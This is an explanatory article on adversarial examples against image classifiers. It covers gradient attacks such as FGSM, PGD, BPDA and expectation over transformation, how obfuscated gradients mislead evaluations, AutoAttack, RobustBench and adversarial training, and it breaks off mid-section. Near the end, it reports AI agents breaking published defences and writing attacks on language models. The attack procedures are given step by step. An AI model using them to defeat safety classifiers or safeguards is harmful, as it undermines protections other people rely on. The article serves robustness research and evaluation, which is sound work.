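# Defending Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples: Adversarial Training Data, Ensembles of Different Classifiers, and Invariant Features

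## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as a defence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's colour values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that used to label the picture correctly now labels it an ostrich. Security researchers call this evasion. It does not change the classifier, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data the classifier learns from. A defence is any change to the classifier, its training or the handling of its inputs that makes such alterations fail.

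Researchers have worked on defences for more than a decade without solving the problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, still describes machine-learning systems as vulnerable. Its examples include stop signs misclassified as speed-limit signs and people in glasses misidentified in high-security settings.

### Scores, losses and gradients

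A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image input is a list of numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1, that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores from the input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

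Training adjusts those weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the correct label scores well and grows as that score falls. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training algorithm lowers the loss by changing the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, many thousands of times.

An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights fixed and the image varying. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the classifier towards a mistake.

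Hand-picked word changes were defeating spam filters as early as 2004, but gradient attacks on neural networks date from 2013, when two groups developed them independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) came from computer security and wanted to know how easily a skilled attacker could evade a detector. They altered an input by following the gradient of the classifier's score downhill, stopping at a fixed distance from the original. On handwritten digits, this turned a "3" into an image that a simple classifier reliably labelled "7", although it only weakly resembled a 7. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF file was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

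Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying what image networks had learned, not how to attack them. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network change its label. According to Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, the group expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. The group called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise was far less harmful than these changes. A network still classified 51% of digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, although their distortion was only about a sixteenth as large.

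### The definition and its budget

Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require two things of an adversarial example: x′ must lie close to x, and the classifier must give x′ a label other than the true label of x. With a number in place of "close", the definition reads

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ c*(x),

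where D measures the size of the change, c is the classifier's answer and c* the true label. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

Most work on images uses one of two measures of size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget caps each value separately and lets the attacker alter all of them at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Changing just one value from 0 to 1, its full range, gives a smaller ℓ2 size of 1 but the largest possible ℓ∞ size, also 1. Many papers on small colour images use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, also written as 0.031 or, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, as 8.

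All this assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label, which limits how large the budget can sensibly be. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change every value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. No classifier could withstand that attack, and none should be expected to.

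An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a specific one. The difference matters when a data set has many similar classes. Labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman is hardly a security failure, so Athalye and colleagues pick target labels at random when they attack classifiers with a thousand classes.

Researchers usually test on two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the competition version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.4 million annotated photographs. Older experiments often use MNIST, a much easier set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

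A classifier has two scores on any of these sets. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Finding the worst possible change exactly is usually intractable, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, so researchers approximate it with the attacks they have. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower it.

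### Two attacks

The cheapest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

1. Compute the loss L for the image x and its true label y.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every input value.
3. Discard the sizes in the gradient and keep only the signs.
4. Raise each value by ε where the sign is positive and lower it by ε where the sign is negative, clipping anything that leaves the valid range.

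The altered input is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). The method uses only the sign of each gradient component, not its size, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each input value separately, so there is no reason to change any value by less than ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

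The weakness lies in the length of the step. A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, and by the time the attacker has moved the full distance ε the best direction may have changed. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking shorter steps and looking again after each one. In the version of Mądry and colleagues it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
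2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget: any value that has drifted more than ε from its original returns to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. A thorough attacker then starts again from other random points and keeps the most damaging result.

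For CIFAR-10 they set ε to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and α to 2. They used seven steps during training and twenty in their hardest test. Four steps of size 2 already cover the distance from the original value to the limit, so the steps mostly serve to correct the direction of the change. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations to be sure their attacks had converged.

Both procedures need the gradient, and therefore access to the model. An attacker with that access and full knowledge of the defence is a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker has no such access and may see only the labels or scores returned for submitted inputs. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2017) outlines the usual way around this: train a substitute model that mimics the target, attack the substitute using gradients, and submit the results to the target. This works because adversarial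 examples made for one classifier tend to fool others, a property called transfer. Biggio and colleagues had already tried this on their PDF detectors, and a substitute trained on just 100 files served the attacker almost as well as the real model.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A 3% change in brightness, invisible at every pixel, can overturn a classifier's confident answer. A linear classifier shows how this happens. Its score is a weighted sum, w·x + b, whose sign decides between two labels. Suppose its input is a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

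Moving one input by 8/255 changes the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.0003. But the attacker knows the sign of each weight and can choose the direction of each change so that all 3,072 changes move the score the same way. The total change is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 30.72, so the score moves by 0.96. If the image had a score of 0.5, its score falls to −0.46 and its label flips.

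If a coin toss instead decides the direction of the change at each input, the changes are as large as before, but most of them cancel. The score then typically moves by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights, about 0.55. This comes to about 0.017, some 55 times less than in the worst case and too small to change the label. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size, reaching 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours. Testing a classifier with random noise is therefore a poor way to predict its behaviour under attack.

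For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on one that told 3s from 7s in MNIST, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because they are too close to linear. This argument has held up less well. Many networks are only piecewise linear, with a different linear rule in each region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The sum above explains how small changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain what happens in a deep network. The extra region crossings are probably one reason PGD benefits from recomputing the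 gradient.

### Three ideas for a defence

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the classifier as it learns, labels them correctly, and trains the classifier on them. Ordinary training only rewards correct answers on the training images themselves. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to give the same answer throughout the small region around each image that the perturbation budget allows, which pushes the boundary between labels away from the data. Developers have long trained classifiers on shifted or mirrored images, but they expect to meet those variations in use. Adversarial examples would almost never occur by accident, and are chosen because the classifier currently gets them wrong.

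Another possible defence is an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose outputs are combined by a vote or an average. If the classifiers have different weaknesses, a change tailored to one should not fool the others, and the combined answer should still be right. If a second classifier in the linear example has weights of the same size but unrelated signs, the change that moves the first score by 0.96 acts like random noise on the second and moves it by about 0.017. But an attacker who knows both classifiers can change only the inputs where the two weights have the same sign, roughly half of them, and move both scores by about 0.48 at once. How much an ensemble can protect depends on how different its members' mistakes are.

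The last approach tries to remove the perturbation before classification. The system first applies an input transformation g, such as removing noise or rounding the brightness values, so it computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The intuition is that the transformation can destroy the attacker's faint, finely tuned change while leaving the content of the picture recognisable. A stricter variant looks for invariant features, which stay the same under every alteration the attacker can make. If an attacker could only brighten a whole image evenly, the differences between neighbouring pixels would be invariant, and a classifier that used only those differences would be immune. Real attackers have more freedom, which makes it difficult to find features that they cannot change but that still distinguish a cat from a dog.

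### What a defence must promise

Carlini and colleagues ask for every defence to come with a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. A usable claim might be that a classifier gets at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images right against a white-box attacker who changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. Anyone trying to refute a claim must stay within its threat model. If the claim covers ℓ2 changes up to a certain size, an adversarial example with a larger change is useful to know about but does not refute it.

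By convention, a defence's method must be treated as public. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that the designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A defence may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. White-box tests are also the norm because they permit the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes. Resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

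Robust accuracy is meaningful only alongside the same model's accuracy on clean images, so the claim needs to include both. A defence can make a classifier more stable by making it less accurate. As an extreme example, a program that labels every picture "frog" never changes its answer, whatever the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test images, it scores 10% on clean images and 10% under any attack.

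Even a well-stated claim is hard to establish, because the defender has to show that no successful attack exists. A failed attack doesn't prove this, since the defence may only have disrupted the gradients the attack relies on, leaving the adversarial examples in place. This is called gradient masking. Certified robustness avoids this doubt with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer.

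The budget is a simplification, since someone who wants to fool a road-sign classifier with stickers has no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues grant this but defend small-norm budgets as a minimum test. They argue that a classifier that fails against faint pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, though one that withstands such changes may still fail against those attackers.

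## How can you tell whether a defence works?

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because even a vulnerable classifier can have high robust accuracy when the attack is poor. Judging a defence therefore requires judging the attacks used to test it.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a new defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A wrong proof is much easier to write than a correct one, so readers should doubt that a defence works until its evaluation has withstood checking. Such doubt is justified, since *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

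### How a fragile classifier can look robust

Ordinary computer arithmetic can be enough to make an attack fail. Most gradient attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the true label y. The network computes these probabilities from its scores z by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

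(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇zᵢ.

Both terms shrink towards zero as p_y approaches 1. If the true label's score leads every other score by 20, each wrong label has a probability of about two in a billion, and the gradient is small but nonzero. Multiplying all the scores by ten preserves their order, so the classifier gives the same answer for every image. But the lead grows to 200, the wrong labels' probabilities drop to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

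Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 classifier in nearly this state. Its gradient was zero for almost every input value, so PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant left its decisions unchanged but let PGD find many more adversarial examples.

### Obfuscated gradients and their remedies

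Gradient masking can arise by accident, as it did there. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design necessarily causes. They distinguish three kinds and give a way to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Many such defences are input transformations of the form f(g(x)). Since the cleaned image g(x) should look much like the original x, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA:

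1. Run the image through the whole defence, including g, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the cleaned image g(x).
3. Use it as if it were the gradient with respect to x, which amounts to pretending that g returned its input unchanged.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step in that direction and repeat.

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them, but over many steps the errors matter little.

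If g's output does not resemble its input, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves roughly like g. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the derivative zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when computing the gradient, but still used the real defence to compute the loss. For some defences, using the smooth version for the loss as well made the attack many times less effective or useless.

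Stochastic gradients come from defences that make a random choice every time they classify an image. The gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to attack the average. If t is the random operation, then

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)],

so the attacker draws several versions of t, computes a gradient for each, and steps in the direction of their mean. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had faced only a single step along a single random gradient in its developers' tests. With ten draws averaged at every step, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

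Another defence randomly resizes each image and pads its borders. Its developers tested it by attacking a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred ten times out of ten.

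Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs many rounds of computation, each feeding the next, because the gradient then contains a product of derivatives from every round. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰ and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷, and neither is useful to an attacker. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator, which is a network trained to produce realistic images. It searches over many rounds for the generated image closest to the input, then classifies that generated image.

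Reparameterisation avoids that search. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the defence g leaves its outputs unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then needs only the gradient of f(h(z)) to search over z. For Defense-GAN, h can be the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues found generated digits that closely resembled the originals and fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would have left these digits unchanged, but the real one searches imperfectly and does not preserve them exactly. The researchers then used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA also cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar defence, from a reported 46% to 9%.

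### Nine defences from one conference

All these examples come from one study by Athalye and colleagues. They examined the nine defences that were accepted in 2018 by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, while staying within each defence's own threat model.

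| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Data set | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Image transformations | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
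| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The study adjusts its ℓ2 distances for the number of pixels, so those budgets are not comparable with the ℓ∞ ones. Including local intrinsic dimensionality is also slightly unfair, because it is a statistic for detecting adversarial examples, and its developers told Athalye and colleagues they had not intended it as a defence. Still, it missed high-confidence adversarial examples made with no knowledge that a detector was in use.

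Both methods without obfuscated gradients are forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either method's accuracy below the claimed level, but the claimed levels differed greatly. Cascade adversarial training reuses adversarial examples made against an earlier model. It kept 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%.

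Adding another defence to adversarial training can make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. This happened because the developers had trained the model on examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened.

### Warning signs

Some of these failures were visible in the developers' own results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients:

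- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so if it does worse it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows more. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% against its developers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model.
- Unlimited perturbations do not reach 100% success. No classifier can withstand them, so any remaining accuracy points to a faulty attack.
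- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, for instance among 100,000 random points within the budget.
- A larger budget does not produce more successes.

An evaluation can pass all five checks and still be wrong. Croce and Hein found that even papers whose authors tried to follow published guidelines overestimated robustness.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

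The obvious response was for developers to design attacks against their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, they attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences. Using only well-known techniques, they reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below what had been claimed. They had chosen the defences to illustrate a range of ideas, so the result does not estimate how many published defences fail, but it does show that reviewers at the best conferences were accepting inadequate tests.

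A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to the new defence. Other evaluators misjudged which attacks were strong. The k-Winners-Take-All defence was designed to break gradients by keeping the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes in jumps, and the gradient describes the loss only up to the next jump. The reported accuracy with adversarial training added was 50.0% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255.

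Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated widely, and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. When they plotted the loss around a clean image, they saw the plateaus. They then estimated the slope over a wider area by averaging the gradients at 20,000 random perturbations around the current point, and took 100 steps this way. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that averaging, the remedy for random defences, can also work against a defence with no randomness.

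An attack can also have good gradients but optimise the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the classifier's scores change. It can spot images made by PGD, which the classifier labels with unusually high confidence. It can also spot images from attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because these lie so close to the boundary between two labels that noise easily changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's scores. The developers had reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught 17% of the images made this way, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

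The study recommends keeping attacks simple. An attacker should target the whole defence if all of it is differentiable, and find the one or two parts that matter if it has many. The loss should rise only when the attack gets closer to success, because even a perfect optimiser can't make up for a bad loss. One defence computed log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing this operation was enough to break the defence. If the gradients are still unhelpful, black-box attacks that query the defended model directly may do better. Attacks transferred from a substitute model are a weaker test. Even the best of them typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

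### Planting an adversarial example

None of this tells a developer when an attack is strong enough. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a direct check, modelled on the unit tests that programmers write for software. They modify the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
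2. Generate many random variations of the image well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one exactly on its edge.
3. Train a new final layer to give one label to the original and the inner variations and another label to those on the edge. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every variation on the edge is a valid adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one.
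5. Run a random search with about the same number of attempts. If it does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which stronger attacks can break. To pass, the attack used in an evaluation had to find planted adversarial examples at least 95% of the time. Eleven of the evaluations failed. In one, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because a coding error let certain internal statistics of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy dropped from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

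Detectors need an extra test, because an attack could pass by fooling the classifier without accounting for the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run the test in reverse, where the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector does flag. An attack that doesn't account for the detector will tend to fail one of the two versions. This revealed a flawed evaluation of a defence with a claimed robust accuracy of 99%, which fell below 12% under a suitable attack.

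Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the planted examples were so common that random search found them over 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the developers had aimed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be trustworthy. The basic version of the test also assumes a standard final layer, so developers of unusual classifiers have to build their own version.

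### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Custom attacks make it hard to compare defences because each defence is tested differently. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a common minimum test. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, which anyone can run without tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of the attacks use an improved PGD called Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on what that size is. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found.

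One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the rescaling problem described earlier disappears. The new loss mattered more than the new step sizes. On 43 defended classifiers, the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD with the same loss left 54.00%, and Auto-PGD with the ratio loss 48.53%.

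Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between labels, and Square Attack is a black-box random search limited to 5,000 queries per image. Square Attack uses no gradients, so masking them cannot stop it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and in 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

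RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks well over a hundred image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It generally excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, because these techniques often hinder gradient attacks without adding robustness. Its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

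AutoAttack results alone are not enough, because AutoAttack cannot adapt to a defence and developers may tune their defences to it, knowingly or not. Zimmermann and colleagues found two defences that attacks from the AutoAttack set had broken even though those attacks failed the unit test, which suggests that better attacks on these defences exist. An ensemble that processes images at several resolutions scored well against AutoAttack, but its accuracy collapsed under an attack designed for it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

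### Measuring more than one budget

A leaderboard score also describes robustness at a single budget, so a classifier that leads at 8/255 may trail at 12/255. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared 30 defended classifiers over a range of budgets and found that their ranking changed. With ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. With ℓ∞ budgets, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two.

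Their alternative uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image. The sizes of these changes give the robust accuracy at every budget ε at once, as the share of images whose smallest known adversarial change is larger than ε. Since different attacks succeed on different images, Scionis and colleagues combine several and keep the smallest change any of them finds. An algorithm divides a fixed number of queries among the attacks, repeatedly giving more to whichever attack offers the greatest improvement per query. They developed these combinations on 17 classifiers and tested them on the other 13.

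To score an attack, they compare its curve of accuracy against budget with the lowest curve that their pool of attacks can produce. With 12,000 queries per image, their ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test classifiers for ℓ1 changes (which limit the sum of all changes), 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞. The gains on this score were less than one percentage point for ℓ∞ but reached almost five points for ℓ2. So for conventional ℓ∞ defences of the kind on the leaderboard, AutoAttack already comes close to the best that this pool can do. The score is relative to the pool, though, so an attack outside it could still lower every curve.

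### Can AI agents find the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. AI agents, language models that can write and run code, have since begun to do that analysis. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, to measure how well they do it. It contains 51 implementations of published defences. The team started from 612,495 papers and narrowed these to 211 diverse defences with public code, but could get the code from only 46 papers to run. They also added 24 cleaner implementations, written to be easy to analyse, from a self-study course.

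An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce altered images within the budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half its clean value. In the final version of the paper, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that a group of agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. The best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

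The first version of the paper, from March 2025, shows where agents got stuck. They had to make the classifier run, make it differentiable, try the fast gradient sign method, and then extend this to an iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage on 31 of the 51 real defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the last on 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary software work on untidy research code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow. But obfuscated gradients were also an obstacle, and the agent never found the right fix when a gradient existed but was not useful for the attack.

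The 63% of real defences that survived are not necessarily robust, since an agent's failure is no better evidence of robustness than any other failed attack. A score of 100% may not be attainable either, because the collection includes some adversarially trained models, which may keep more than half their clean accuracy under any known attack. The agents in these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with a library of earlier attacks and a program to score new ones wrote white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods.

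## How does adversarial training work?

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as one formula, in which θ stands for all the network's weights:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the part in brackets, the attacker takes one image x with true label y and looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss L the most. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average (E) over all images. Ordinary training uses the same formula with δ fixed at zero. If the worst loss were close to zero for an image, no change within the budget could fool the classifier on it.

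Neither part can be solved exactly for a deep network, so the method approximates both. For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. This suggests that a single PGD run raises the loss about as much as any gradient attack could, although PGD could still miss a rare change that is much worse.

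Solving the outer part requires the gradient of a maximum, and the worst δ depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions, the developer can find the worst input, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on it. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because they are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

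### One training step

In the CIFAR-10 version, a training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget and run seven steps of PGD against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
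5. Throw the altered images away and take the next batch.

Each update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one, because it needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights. One PGD run per image is enough in each epoch (a full pass through the training set), because the next epoch attacks the same image again from a new random start. Mądry and colleagues train only on the altered images, whereas earlier versions of adversarial training mixed altered and clean ones.

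The method also needs a large network. The boundary between two labels has to avoid a small box around every training image, which requires a more complicated shape than avoiding the images alone. Some of the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

### A case with an exact solution

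For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a closed form. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let s = w·x + b be the score. The product y·s, called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right. The usual loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·s)), which rises as the margin falls. An attacker can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, using the change δ = −εy·sign(w). The worst-case loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived in 2014, is therefore

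log(1 + exp(−(y·s − ε‖w‖₁))).

In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, ε‖w‖₁ was 0.96, so the attack reduces an image's margin from 1.2 to 0.24 and raises its loss from about 0.26 to about 0.58. The classifier still labels the image correctly, but the image has nearly twice as much influence on the next update because the slope of the loss is 0.44 instead of 0.23.

The formula also shows that making a weight larger helps only if its input supports the correct label by more than ε on average, since the attacker can reduce that support by ε. Training therefore shrinks the weights on inputs that are only weakly related to the label, which would otherwise let an attacker combine thousands of tiny changes into a large effect.

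The developer has to generate new adversarial examples throughout training because the worst change depends on the signs of the weights, which can change. If the developer altered the images once and kept reusing them, the stored changes would always point one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1, so the classifier could learn to infer the label from the changes. If every weight in the example switched sign, the stored changes would add 0.96 to each margin, but a new attack on the switched weights would still subtract 0.96. The classifier would do very well on its training data and be as vulnerable as before.

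### Separating accuracy from stability

The min-max objective uses one loss for two purposes: giving clean images the right label and keeping that label under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the two. A classifier can fail on an image either because it already mislabels the clean version or because it labels the clean version correctly but a boundary lies within reach of the attacker. The robust error is the sum of the two error rates. Their method, TRADES, gives each its own term:

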